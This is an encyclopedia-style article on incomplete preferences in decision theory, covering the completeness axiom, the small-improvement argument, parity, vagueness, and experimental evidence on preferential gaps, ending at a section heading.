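# Incomplete preferences: choosing between options that cannot be ranked

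## What it means for preferences to be incomplete

In decision theory and economics, an agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it prefers neither to the other and is not indifferent between them. Standard theory rules this out with the completeness axiom, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Economists and philosophers have disagreed since the mid-twentieth century about whether real people satisfy the axiom and whether a rational agent has to.

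The best-known case comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who published it in 1986. A person has to choose between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and would succeed at either. Neither career seems better than the other, but they don't seem exactly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that if they were, any small improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one. Suppose the law firm raises the salary slightly. The offer is now better than the firm's old one, but most people who were torn between law and music would still be torn.

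Contrast a real tie, such as two identical tins of soup on a shelf. A penny off one of them settles the matter. So "neither is better" and "they are equal" are different claims, and the career case appears to satisfy the first without the second. (Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument, and it has critics.)

### From weak preference to completeness

One relation is enough to define the others. An agent weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≽ Y, when it ranks X at least as high as Y. For any pair there are two things to ask, whether X ≽ Y and whether Y ≽ X, and the answers can combine in four ways:

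- X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. The agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. ("Prefers" on its own normally means this.)
- Y ≽ X holds and X ≽ Y does not. The agent strictly prefers Y.
- Both hold. The agent is indifferent, written X ~ Y.
- Neither holds. The agent has a preferential gap between X and Y.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, uses the same definitions but calls the last state "incomparability". Many philosophers reserve that word for a fact about the value of the options, rather than about anyone's attitude towards them.

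The transitivity axiom requires that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. The completeness axiom requires that for every X and Y, at least one of X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X holds, which rules out the fourth case on the list. An agent's preferences can be transitive without being complete, and most work on incomplete preferences assumes that they are transitive.

There are two quick ways to make completeness true by definition, but neither removes the problem. One is to define indifference as the absence of strict preference, so that every gap counts as a tie. But the person in Raz's case is then "indifferent" between the old legal offer and music, and between music and the improved legal offer, yet prefers the improved offer to the old one. Indifference is no longer transitive, so it no longer means that two options rank equally, and we still need other terms to distinguish ties from gaps.

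The other way is to say that agents prefer whatever they choose. Everyone then has complete preferences, because anyone who must take one of two options takes one, and no single choice could show otherwise. Lederman cites the economist Michael Mandler for the distinction between preference in this "revealed" sense and preference as a psychological state, which is naturally thought of as incomplete. If the clarinettist signs with the law firm because the deadline is Friday, it does not follow that she ranked law at least as high as music, either before or after Friday. Mandler has also used incompleteness to explain why people tend to keep what they already have. Someone who cannot rank two jobs might keep the first when offered the second, and might equally have kept the second when offered the first.

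### Two scales and four options

Careers are too rich to calculate with, so a stylised example helps. Suppose that two scales both count and that the agent has no exchange rate between them. Each option gets a pair of scores. The agent prefers one option to another only if it is higher on both scales, and is indifferent only between options with identical scores. There are four options:

A = (10, 4), B = (4, 10), A+ = (11, 5), B+ = (5, 11).

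If the first score stands for financial security and the second for artistic fulfilment, A is roughly the legal career and B the musical one. The plus sign marks a sweetening, a small improvement that makes the new option preferable to the old. Here the sweetening adds one point on each scale.

| Pair | First scale | Second scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 11 > 10 | 5 > 4 | A+ preferred |
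| B+ and B | 5 > 4 | 11 > 10 | B+ preferred |
| A and B | 10 > 4 | 4 < 10 | gap |
| A+ and B | 11 > 4 | 5 < 10 | gap |
| A and B+ | 10 > 5 | 4 < 11 | gap |
| A+ and B+ | 11 > 5 | 5 < 11 | gap |

In this numerical version of Raz's case, A+ beats A but not B, even though B does not beat A. These preferences are consistent. The relation is transitive, since if X is higher than Y on both scales and Y is higher than Z on both, then X is higher than Z on both. The agent also knows every score, so its failure to rank A against B does not come from ignorance of what the options contain.

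The rule is stricter than most people's preferences. An option scoring a million on the first scale and 9 on the second would still not beat B, because 9 is less than 10. Lederman uses a very similar rule for a consumer who cares about apples and oranges, and he admits that a ban on all trade-offs is implausible for many applications. People who defend incomplete preferences generally think that a large enough gain on one dimension outweighs a loss on another. A less strict rule could allow for that. Suppose the agent has no single exchange rate between the scales but is sure that neither deserves more than twice the weight of the other, and prefers one option to another when it has the higher weighted total at every weighting in that range. Then (40, 4) beats B comfortably. All six rows of the table are the same under either rule, but the strict one is easier to check by eye.

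### What completeness buys

The most famous use of the axiom is in the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* appeared in 1944. The theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. It assumes that an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive, and adds two further axioms. Continuity means, roughly, that if the agent prefers f to g and g to h, then the agent prefers some mixture of f and h to g, and prefers g to some other mixture of them. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.

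If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first's expected utility (the probability-weighted average of u) is at least as high as the second's. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. The agent therefore behaves as if it were maximising the average of u, whatever it actually thinks about.

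Completeness enters when we assign utilities to outcomes. We give the worst outcome utility 0 and the best outcome utility 1. To find the utility of an outcome in between, we compare having it for certain with a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The agent prefers the sure thing when p is low and the lottery when p is high. The utility is the one value of p in between at which the agent is indifferent.

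To apply the same method to A = (10, 4), let (0, 0) be the worst outcome and (20, 20) the best, and suppose for now that the agent judges a lottery by its average score on each scale. A lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p, and the worst otherwise, averages 20p on both scales. It beats A when 20p exceeds 10, so when p is above 0.5. A beats the lottery when 20p is less than 4, so when p is below 0.2. From 0.2 to 0.5 the agent has a preferential gap instead of a single switching point. Picking one number from that interval would impose a weighting of the two scales that the agent has not chosen.

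Robert Aumann, a mathematician who later won the Nobel prize in economics, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962). He considered it inaccurate as a description of real people, but conceded that the same is true of other axioms. He singled out completeness because he also found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, as a standard that a rational person ought to meet. He asked whether rationality really demands a definite comparison between all possible lotteries, even when the basic outcomes are few.

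Completeness over lotteries requires an agent to prefer one or be indifferent for every pair of lotteries, and even three outcomes generate infinitely many lotteries. Someone who violates transitivity by preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has preferences that seem to conflict, whereas someone with a gap only lacks a preference. This intuition doesn't prove that agents can safely violate completeness, and a defender of the axiom can still argue that gaps cause trouble once the agent has to act.

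A good deal of utility theory still holds without completeness. Aumann developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that never assumes it. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the theorems was false as stated and repaired it with stronger assumptions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) later showed, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, that the remaining standard axioms yield a set of utilities instead of a single one.

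### Attitudes, options and values

The discussion so far has been about an agent's preferences, but Raz was making a claim about value. He held that neither career is better than the other and that they are not equally good. Such options are incomparable, whatever anyone feels about them. Incomparability and gaps in preference often go together, since noticing that neither career is better is a good reason to have no preference between them. But either can occur without the other. A person may like music more, and so have a definite preference between two careers of incomparable value. Or she may have a gap between two pension plans because she has never formed a view, even though one is in fact better for her.

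Usage in this area is a mess. Raz himself says "incommensurable" for options where it is false that "either one is better than the other or they are of equal value", a definition that an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes. The philosopher Ruth Chang objects to running the two words together. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, keeps "incommensurable" for things that share no unit of measurement. The idea goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. (Chang is also stricter about "incomparable". She thinks there may be a fourth way for options to compare, besides better, worse and equal, and she would not count options related in that way as incomparable.)

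Incommensurable values make gaps possible, but they do not put a gap between every pair of options that involve them, because lacking a common unit is a much weaker condition than being impossible to rank. In Chang's example, someone chooses between spending a bonus on a new car and giving it to Oxfam. There may be no unit that measures both, but giving the money away can still be morally better. Justice and mercy plausibly share no unit either, but a state policy of proportionate punishment does more for a government's legitimacy than one traffic warden's merciful decision to skip a ticket. In the two-scale example, the scales have no common unit, but the agent easily ranks A+ over A. It would also rank A over an option scoring (3, 3), which is mediocre on both scales.

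So even if two values have no common measure, it doesn't follow that the options cannot be ranked, though Chang thinks several philosophers have made this inference. She also argues that particular options can be comparable even if the values they represent are incomparable in the abstract. For example, even if happiness and the pleasures of eating were incomparable as contributions to a good life, achieving a lifelong goal could still contribute more than a lukewarm cup of coffee. We therefore have to look at the particular options to tell whether they are comparable.

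Chang argues that two options can be comparable or incomparable only in some particular respect, just as a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in length, mass or some other respect. One career may be clearly better than another for financial stability while the two are incomparable in the sense of purpose they would give. In the numerical example, A beats B by 10 to 4 if only the first scale matters, but the two cannot be ranked when both scales count.

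### Best options and undominated options

Gaps split apart two ideas that most people use interchangeably. An option is best, among those available, if the agent weakly prefers it to every other. An option is undominated if there is no other available option that the agent prefers to it, and dominated if there is one. (Game theorists use "dominated" for a related idea about strategies, which does not matter here.)

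When preferences are complete, the undominated options are exactly the best ones. If the agent prefers nothing on the menu to X, then for any other option Y, completeness implies that it either prefers X to Y or is indifferent between them. In both cases X ≽ Y, so X is best. This argument fails when preferences are incomplete, because the agent may neither prefer X to Y nor be indifferent between them. For example, if the menu contains only A and B and there is a preference gap between them, both are undominated and neither is best.

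The economist Amartya Sen distinguished optimisation from maximisation. Optimisation means choosing an option that is at least as good as every alternative, while maximisation only requires choosing one that is not worse than any alternative. The second term can be slightly misleading, because in economics "maximising" usually suggests making a single quantity as large as possible, and Sen's definition doesn't require such a quantity.

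An agent with transitive preferences and a finite menu can always find an undominated option, though not necessarily a best one, no matter how many pairs of options it cannot rank. It can start with any option and keep switching to one it prefers. Transitivity prevents it from returning to an option it has left, so on a finite menu it must eventually reach an option to which it prefers nothing.

Whether an option is undominated depends on what else is available. On a menu of A and B, A is undominated. Adding A+ makes A dominated but not B, so the agent has two undominated options, A+ and B, and still no best one. Adding B+ then makes B dominated too. To have a best option, the menu would need something like (12, 12), which is higher than all four on both scales.

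## How to tell whether two options are really incomparable

A chooser who cannot find a best option on a menu may have a preferential gap. She may also face a tie, or one option may be better without her knowing which. All three can make her hesitate and feel much the same. The standard way to tell them apart is the small-improvement test, which Raz used informally in his career case. The test rules out ties fairly well, but it does much less to rule out ignorance, vagueness and a couple of stranger possibilities, which are the subject of most of the philosophical dispute.

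### The test and its premises

Chang illustrates the steps with someone who compares a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea only by which tastes better to her.

1. She judges that neither the coffee nor the tea tastes better than the other.
2. She judges that a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea tastes better than the plain one.
3. She judges that the fragrant tea does not taste better than the coffee.
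4. If the coffee and the plain tea were equally good, anything better than the plain tea would also be better than the coffee.
5. So if they were equally good, the fragrant tea would be better than the coffee. But she has just judged that it isn't, so they are not equally good.

Steps 1 to 3 are judgements about particular cups. Step 4 is a form of transitivity, and step 5 follows from the rest. These steps are enough to show that she has a preferential gap. Showing that the coffee and the tea are incomparable in value requires the further premise that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare. Chang calls this premise the Trichotomy Thesis and rejects it. She accepts every step of the test but denies that the coffee and the tea are incomparable.

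Step 4 needs more justification than it seems to. The three judgements, transitivity and completeness cannot all be true, but that doesn't settle which to give up. Raleigh (2023) argues in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* that the test gives no effective reason to reject completeness unless we already have an independent reason to prefer transitivity. Someone who wants to keep completeness could reply that the drinker is indifferent between the coffee and each tea, and that her indifference isn't transitive.

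Raleigh is right about the logic, but for value the independent reason is easy to find. Two people who are each exactly as tall as a third are as tall as each other, and it is hard to see what "equally good" could mean if it worked differently. The reply is stronger for preferences, because people's powers of discrimination are limited. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar. A drinker might be indifferent between neighbouring cups all the way down a long row, each one grain sweeter than the last, and still prefer the first cup to the final one. Her indifference is then intransitive even though her preferences have no gaps. To guard against this, the test should use a sweetening that the chooser notices at once. For a legal career, an extra thousand pounds a year is a better sweetening than an extra pound.

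The evidence for one of the three judgements can also count against another. If the drinker thinks that neither the coffee nor the tea is better because they strike her as about equally good, she has some reason to expect that a noticeable improvement would make the tea better than the coffee, which counts against step 3. She can therefore have decent evidence for each judgement alone but rather weak evidence for all three together. This doesn't refute the test, but it does mean that in step 3 she needs to compare the fragrant tea with the coffee afresh, rather than infer the answer from how hard the original comparison felt.

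### One range of weights, several readings

The two-scale example shows why a positive result leaves many questions unanswered. The options were A = (10, 4), B = (4, 10) and A+ = (11, 5). Let w be the weight on the first scale and 1 − w the weight on the second. Then A is worth 4 + 6w, B is worth 10 − 6w and A+ is worth 5 + 6w. A beats B when w is above 1/2, and A+ beats B when w is above 5/12.

Suppose, as in the less strict rule, that neither scale deserves more than twice the weight of the other, so that w lies between 1/3 and 2/3. A beats B at some weights in this range and loses to B at others, and so does A+. The test is therefore positive, and it would stay positive until the sweetening exceeded two points on each scale. The sweetened A would then beat B at every weight in the range.

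The range of weights could mean that exactly one weight is correct and the chooser doesn't know which, that the word "better" is too imprecise to determine a single weight, or that several weights are acceptable and a reasonable person may use any of them. The arithmetic and the result of the test are the same in each case, so we need other evidence to decide between these readings.

### Ignorance of which option is better

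Moon (2018), in *Value Incommensurability and Practical Reason*, sorts hard comparisons into two kinds. In ontological incommensurability, neither option is better, they are not equal, and further knowledge would not change this. In epistemic incommensurability, one option is better or the two are equal, but the chooser cannot tell which. The chooser Moon has in mind knows everything relevant about what two careers would be like and still doesn't know how they compare overall. He sets aside people who merely lack facts or time.

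According to Moon, someone can know all the facts about an option and still not know its total value, because values rarely combine by simple addition. Bad grammar usually makes a novel worse, but it improves *Huckleberry Finn* because it captures the way the characters speak. Confidence makes someone a better teacher up to a point, and then a worse one. Taste normally matters more than looks in a dish, but a spectacular enough sugar sculpture could make up for being bland. Moon compares this with drugs, which may reinforce or cancel each other when a patient takes them together. Pharmacologists find these interactions difficult to model even though they can observe the effects, and nobody can observe value in that way.

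Ignorance would explain the sweetening result. A person who doesn't know whether law is much better or much worse than music will not change her mind because of a modest pay rise. The legal philosopher Donald Regan explains all such cases this way. He thinks every practical comparison is about how much of one thing, goodness, each option contains, so there is always an answer even if we never find it. Raz thought the opposite was so obvious in the career case that it "hardly needs arguing".

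A comparison that stays hard when nothing relevant is left to find out would be evidence against the ignorance reading. Philosophers have offered several examples. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Sartre's story of a student who has to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Wang supposes that the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much better off his mother would be if he stayed. The choice still seems hard. Ignorance about the consequences can't explain this, but ignorance of how to weigh them still could, and that is the kind Moon means.

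Chang has a case that addresses this reply more directly. A philosophy department's hiring committee compares the written work of two candidates, Aye and Bea, for philosophical talent. The members are experts who have read everything, consulted widely and argued at length. They all conclude that neither candidate's work shows more talent and that the two are not equal. Anyone who thinks that one candidate really is better has to explain how a group of careful, informed people all made the same mistake.

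Moon's explanation is that the members know what philosophical talent consists of, but may not know how originality, rigour and the rest combine in these two particular bodies of work. Their agreement is only impressive if they agree for the same reasons. If one member thinks that Aye's originality roughly offsets her carelessness, while another thinks she is careful but unoriginal, they disagree about how talent works even though they reach the same conclusion. Chang's argument also requires cases like this committee's to be common, but real committees include people who have only skimmed the file.

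The coffee and tea example was supposed to be harder to explain away, because nobody else can overrule the drinker about what tastes better to her. Chang says that the drinker's judgement settles the matter. Moon responds with the example of someone at a brewery who sips an English porter and a Belgian tripel and says the tripel is better. After drinking both glasses slowly and attentively, she decides that she was wrong and the porter was better all along. If her judgement settled the matter, she could not have been wrong. Chang could reply that her taste changed during the evening. Perhaps it did, but people do sometimes seem to discover that a first impression of their own taste was mistaken.

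Moon argues that choosers can seldom tell whether they face incomparability or their own ignorance, and that they should divide their confidence between the two. A voter might think it 80% likely that one of two candidates is better or that they are equal, in some way too complicated for her to see, and 20% likely that they are truly incomparable. Moon also argues that even people who feel sure should keep a tiny probability of being wrong. This last point is trivial, since it applies equally to the existence of ghosts, as he more or less says himself. But his stronger claim seems right for big cases like law and music. Neither Raz nor Regan has given a reason to be nearly certain either way, except to people who already accept a theory of value that settles the matter.

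Two options can also seem incomparable because an analyst knows too little about the chooser's preferences. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes how analysts model those preferences. In some methods, the analyst starts with a large class of possible rankings, discards those that conflict with the person's answers so far, and counts one option as definitely preferred only when all the remaining rankings agree. The other pairs are unranked only because the analyst has not asked enough questions. Other methods leave gaps even when the analyst knows everything. For example, a method may not allow an option to rank above another if it is drastically worse on any single criterion, however well it does on the rest. The analyst can investigate the gaps by asking more questions. If unranked pairs keep disappearing, they were unranked because the analyst lacked information.

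### Vagueness in "better"

The philosopher John Broome proposed that apparent incomparability is vagueness. Some men are clearly bald, some are clearly not, and for others there is no definite answer. "Better than" might be vague in the same way.

We can compare a fixed option B with a long series of versions of A that improve in tiny steps from dreadful to superb. B is clearly better than the worst versions and clearly worse than the best. Between them is a zone where it doesn't seem right to call either option better. If this zone contains real incomparability, then it is false there that A is better and false that B is better. But the zone's edges don't look sharp, so near the upper edge there should be versions of A for which it is definitely false that B is better, but unclear whether A is better.

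Broome's main premise, the collapsing principle, is that if it is false that B is better and not false that A is better, then A is better. This rules out cases where B is clearly not better but it is unclear whether A is. Any incomparability in the zone would therefore have a sharp edge, at some exact penny of salary, between incomparable and better. Such an edge is hard to believe, so Broome concludes that the zone is vague throughout and contains no incomparability.

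This clever argument depends almost entirely on the collapsing principle, and critics have produced counterexamples to it. A more basic objection is that the principle rules out a case that seems ordinary near the edge of a vague comparison, where B is definitely not better than A and it is borderline whether A is better than B. Anyone who believes that incomparability has vague boundaries will want a reason for ruling this case out.

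Vagueness is a problem for the small-improvement test even if Broome's own argument fails. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Chang defines two items as incomparable when it is *false* that any of the basic ways of comparing holds between them. But someone running the test mostly notices that she can't truthfully say that the coffee is better, that the tea is better, or that they are equal. If "better" is vague, each of those statements could fail to be true without being false.

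The difference matters for completeness. Go back to the weights and treat each exact value of w between 1/3 and 2/3 as one way of making "better" precise. At every such value, A is better, or B is better, or they are equal. On one well-known theory of vagueness, a sentence is true if it comes out true on every way of making its terms precise. By that standard "A is better, or B is better, or they are equal" is true even though none of its three parts is. Vagueness therefore leaves completeness standing as a claim about value, while incomparability makes it false. (Some philosophers hold instead that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On their view the vagueness diagnosis turns back into the ignorance diagnosis.)

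Defenders of the test can reply to Espinoza that the mere possibility of indeterminacy doesn't show that the drinker's judgements are wrong. If she judges it false that the coffee is better, a critic has to give her a reason to say only that it is "not true". That seems fair, but the dispute is then about how much to trust such judgements rather than about the logic of the test, and few people have firm intuitions about the difference between "false" and "not true".

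Chang replies to the vagueness diagnosis by comparing how it would be reasonable to settle each kind of case. If a paint sample is on the borderline between red and orange, someone who has to file it can call it red without leaving anything important unresolved. Sartre's student would be missing something if he settled his problem by deciding to use the word "better" in a way that favours his mother. This is decent evidence that the two situations feel different, but weaker evidence that they are different, because the student has much more to lose. We would also expect people to agonise over a vague boundary if a prison sentence depended on it.

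### A fourth way to compare

Chang herself thinks the options are comparable, in the fourth way that she calls being on a par. Rabinowicz (2007), in *Modeling parity and incomparability*, explains her reasoning using Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems the greater artist. They are not equally great either, because a slightly improved Mozart would not obviously surpass Michelangelo. Yet calling them incomparable would be strange, since we seem to be comparing them.

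Chang's positive case for parity is what she calls the chaining argument. It starts with a sculptor so bad that he is plainly worse than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. We then improve the sculptor a little at a time, each time in one respect and leaving everything else about him unchanged, until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang assumes that no single small improvement of this kind could turn someone comparable with Mozart into someone incomparable with him. If so, the final sculptor is comparable with Mozart too, and since none of the three usual relations holds between them, there must be a fourth.

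The premise is false for some ways of comparing things. The strict rule in the two-scale example ranks A = (10, 4) above (3, 3). If the lower option gains one point on the second scale, making it (3, 4), A is no longer higher on both scales, so the rule no longer ranks the two. A small improvement in one respect has made them incomparable. Chang accepts this and restricts her premise to comparisons in which we balance considerations informally instead of applying a rule, which presumably include comparisons of artistic greatness.

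Even with that restriction, the argument looks much like the paradox of the heap. One grain is not a heap, adding a grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, and so no amount of sand is a heap. That argument fails because "heap" is vague, and "comparable" may be vague too. Rabinowicz mentions this worry in passing. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, makes it his main objection and argues that Chang's defence deals with only one of the two ways in which vagueness could undermine the argument. The problem is serious because the chaining argument, like the heap argument, can fail even if we can't identify the step that goes wrong.

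So parity remains possible, but the chaining argument doesn't establish it. Whether parity exists matters less to whether an agent's preferences are complete than the amount written about it might suggest. Someone who regards two options as on a par, and so neither prefers one nor is indifferent, has a preferential gap. Chang adds a claim about the value of the options, which matters if we think a justified choice requires options that compare in some positive way.

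### Several permissible rankings

The remaining diagnosis depends on what a reasonable person may prefer. Rabinowicz builds on a proposal by Joshua Gert and on an older idea that calling something good means saying it deserves a favourable attitude. One option is better than another if anyone familiar with both is rationally required to prefer it. Two options are equally good if indifference is required. They are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. They are incomparable if a preferential gap is required, meaning that a reasonable person would not rank them at all.

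This gives parity a clear meaning without a mysterious fourth attitude, and it also explains the test. In the weights example, a reasonable person may use any w from 1/3 to 2/3. A ranks above B on some of these weights and below B on others, so either preference is permissible. The same is true of A+ and B. But A+ ranks above A on every weight, so preferring A+ to A is required.

Gert's version compared options by the range of strengths with which a person might reasonably prefer them. Rabinowicz argues that such ranges cannot represent the structure of value comparisons, and the example illustrates one reason. Across the permitted weights, A is worth 6 to 8 and A+ is worth 7 to 9. Because these ranges overlap, they don't settle whether A+ is better, even though A+ is one point ahead at every weight. Rabinowicz therefore considers each ranking as a whole and looks for the verdicts on which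 all the rankings agree.

In later work, Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz apply this to a single person in two minds. According to Wang, they compare such a person to a jury whose members each hold one of the permissible rankings, and they call two options incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either. Rabinowicz had earlier called this same condition parity.

One way to test whether several rankings are permissible is to ask people about others who choose differently. Suppose two equally well-informed people rank law and music in opposite ways. At least one of them is mistaken if law is the better career and we just can't see it, but neither is if both rankings are permissible. Many people would say that a friend who chose music over law made no mistake, and this is probably the best evidence for the permissible-rankings view. But they might say so only to be polite, and even if they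 believe it, they could be wrong.

Chang does not accept that facts about value reduce to facts about permissible preference. The reduction would also be circular if preferring tea were just judging that tea is better, because "better" could not then be explained by saying which preferences are required. Rabinowicz avoids this by treating preferences as dispositions to choose or as emotional attitudes. He also has to assume that the person is familiar with the options in a way that doesn't include knowing facts about their value, and he admits that this condition is hard to state precisely. Moon's problem returns here, because someone who knows everything except how the values combine may find both rankings reasonable only because she can't see the answer.

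### What choices reveal

The philosophers' tests rely on introspection, which makes economists uneasy. But Wang argues that choice behaviour alone cannot clearly distinguish incommensurability (his word for what the small-improvement test detects) from equality or uncertainty. Someone might book a holiday in Lisbon rather than Barcelona because he prefers Lisbon, because he couldn't rank the cities and picked one arbitrarily, or because he was stuck at first and then talked himself into preferring Lisbon, and the booking would be the same in each case.

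This is obviously correct for a single choice, but experimenters observe many choices and can change the options from one choice to the next. Four experiments try to use this by giving subjects an alternative to simply picking an option.

Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer ran an experiment in 2006 in which people choosing between lotteries could postpone committing at a small cost. Someone who has a clear preference or is indifferent gains nothing by waiting, so they should not pay. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded from their subjects' willingness to pay that preferences were significantly incomplete. Their design distinguishes incomparability from indifference better than it distinguishes it from uncertainty, because a person who expects to understand her tastes better next week also has a reason to pay for the delay.

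Miguel Costa-Gomes and co-authors (2022) used real goods to compare two groups. One group had to choose something from every menu, and the other could defer the choice at a small cost. The people who could defer made more consistent choices, on the whole, when they did choose, as we would expect if forced choices include some arbitrary picks between unranked options. But people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves, and a fair comparison has to allow for that. It also has to allow for the possibility that people may defer merely because a menu is tiring to think about.

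Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) had subjects compare a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, and let them ask for a random draw instead of choosing. They varied how attractive the known bet was, which makes this a small-improvement test with money. A person who is indifferent at one level should take the known bet as soon as it gets better, so indifference explains a request for the draw at one level at most. Subjects who asked for the draw at several levels were therefore not simply indifferent. They may still have had complete preferences, though, and wanted the draw because randomising between the two bets can reduce exposure to the unknown odds.

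Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti studied gambles more directly. They asked people to rank the gambles, let them leave pairs unranked, and based payments on preferences estimated from the rankings. About 40% of subjects left at least one pair unranked, though not often. When subjects had to choose, they were less consistent and reversed their preferences more often. Costa-Gomes and his co-authors had found the same pattern with a different design, so the view that forced choices are less consistent has reasonable support.

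A fifth experiment shows what goes wrong if researchers allow for ties but not for gaps. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) gave 138 people 50 menus of gift cards, each option worth £20, and let them select as many options from a menu as they liked. People who selected everything on a menu stood to receive one of its options at random. Those who selected only some could make their final pick from among them, and lost money if they switched to something they had not selected. When a menu had two options, people selected both about 16% of the time, taking 7.6 seconds on average, compared with 5.8 seconds when they selected only one. The choices of 100 of the 138 people were close to those of an agent with complete preferences, and 83 of those 100 showed at least one tie.

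Gerasimou interprets a double selection as indifference because his analysis assumes that preferences are complete. But someone who can't rank a supermarket card against a bookshop card could also be content to select both. The slower responses don't distinguish the two cases, since, as he points out, ticking two boxes takes longer than ticking one. The experimenter could test for the difference by adding £1 to one of the cards and repeating the menu. People who were indifferent should now select only the improved card, while those who couldn't rank the two might well still select both.

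### Inconsistency as evidence

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) looked for incompleteness in contradictions between forced choices. Their data came from an earlier experiment in which 154 people each made 50 decisions. In each decision, the person divided a budget between three accounts, only one of which would pay out. One account had a known 1/3 chance of paying, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. The prices of the accounts changed from one decision to the next.

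A version with two accounts gives an example of a contradiction. Suppose the budget is 60, and a token costs 1 in the first account and 2 in the second. The person buys 18 of the first and 21 of the second. In a later round the prices are swapped, and she buys 21 of the first and 18 of the second. Each time, she could have bought the other bundle for 57 and spent the remaining 3 on extra tokens. So she chose each bundle over a sweetened version of the other.

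An agent with complete and transitive preferences never makes this pair of choices, because if the bundles were tied, the extra tokens would break the tie. An agent who can't rank the bundles may make both choices without making a mistake, provided that the agent still can't rank them after the tokens are added. Economists call such a pair of choices a violation of the weak axiom of revealed preference.

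Only 20 of the 154 subjects had no violations, and the median subject had four. The violations were mostly small. Dembo and colleagues measured them by how much they would have to shrink every budget to remove the contradictions, which is 5% in the two-account example. For the median subject it was 3.6%. With three accounts, they could also separate these pairwise contradictions from longer cycles, in which someone chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X without directly reversing any choice. Longer cycles suggest a failure of transitivity. Only 25 subjects had a longer cycle that didn't contain a pairwise contradiction, and every subject with any kind of cycle also had a pairwise contradiction.

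Dembo and colleagues attribute the pairwise contradictions to incomplete preferences, but their result shows only that these subjects did not act on one fixed, complete ranking in all 50 rounds. People can also contradict themselves because they misclick, get bored, or change their minds. Since no one could decline to choose, the experiment cannot show which contradictions came from incomplete preferences. The evidence would be stronger if the same people contradicted themselves on just the pairs they had left unranked when free to do so.

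### How far Wang is right

Forced choices can be more informative if the experimenter repeats them and picks the pairs carefully. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a person who has no fixed trade-off between two values and, when forced to choose, uses whatever weight comes to mind. It warns that such answers make a fully rational person look error-prone to a machine-learning system trained on them.

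In the two-scale example, suppose the person draws w at random from between 1/3 and 2/3 each time she chooses, with every value equally likely. She would pick A over B half the time. She would pick A+ over B whenever w is above 5/12, which is 75% of the time. She would pick A+ over A every time, because A+ scores higher than A at every weight in that range.

Someone who is truly indifferent between A and B but makes random slips will choose differently from someone with a gap. She always uses equal weights, so A and B are each worth 7 to her and A+ is worth 8. If her slips depend only on how far apart two options are, she will pick A+ over A exactly as often as she picks A+ over B, whereas the person with a gap won't. A real experiment would be messier, because people make fewer slips when they can see at a glance that one option is better in every respect. Still, choices alone can distinguish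 a gap from a noisy tie, so Wang's claim about equality is too strong.

Uncertainty seems hard to distinguish from incomparability by observing choices. Someone who believes there is a single correct trade-off, but doesn't know what it is and guesses afresh each time, will choose with exactly the same frequencies as someone who has no fixed trade-off. She might also pay to postpone the choice, defer when allowed, and leave the pair unranked. Asking her directly may not help much either. Wang doubts that ordinary respondents can reliably tell "incomparable" from "not sure", and Moon doubts that philosophers can.

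Experimenters can remove some kinds of uncertainty and check whether the apparent gaps remain. Dembo and colleagues compared their subjects with 168 people who faced the same task but knew that each account had a 1/3 chance of paying. The median number of pairwise contradictions was four in both groups, and the budget reduction needed to remove them was 3.1% for those who knew the odds and 3.6% for those who did not. Nielsen and Rigotti also found similar amounts of incompleteness when people knew the odds, and attributed it more to imprecise tastes than to imprecise beliefs. So ignorance of the probabilities is probably not the main source of the apparent gaps in these experiments. But subjects may also not know how much they ought to care about a safe return compared with a large one, and experimenters cannot tell them the answer.

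## Why some options fit on no single scale

A preferential gap, whatever its cause, makes it impossible to represent the agent's preferences with one number per option. A scalar measure u gives every option a real number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers only when the agent is indifferent. Since u(X) and u(Y) are real numbers, there are only three possibilities for any two options X and Y: u(X) is larger and the agent prefers X, u(Y) is larger and it prefers Y, or they are equal and it is indifferent. An agent whose preferences have a scalar measure therefore has complete preferences, so an agent with even one gap has no scalar measure.

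In the two-scale example, no single scale can match the agent's preferences. Suppose we give A = (10, 4) and B = (4, 10) the same number, 7, because the agent prefers neither. A+ = (11, 5) must then get more than 7, because the agent prefers it to A. But this also ranks A+ above B, even though the agent has no preference between those two. Giving A and B different numbers doesn't help, because that ranks one above the other.

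### Complete preferences without a scale

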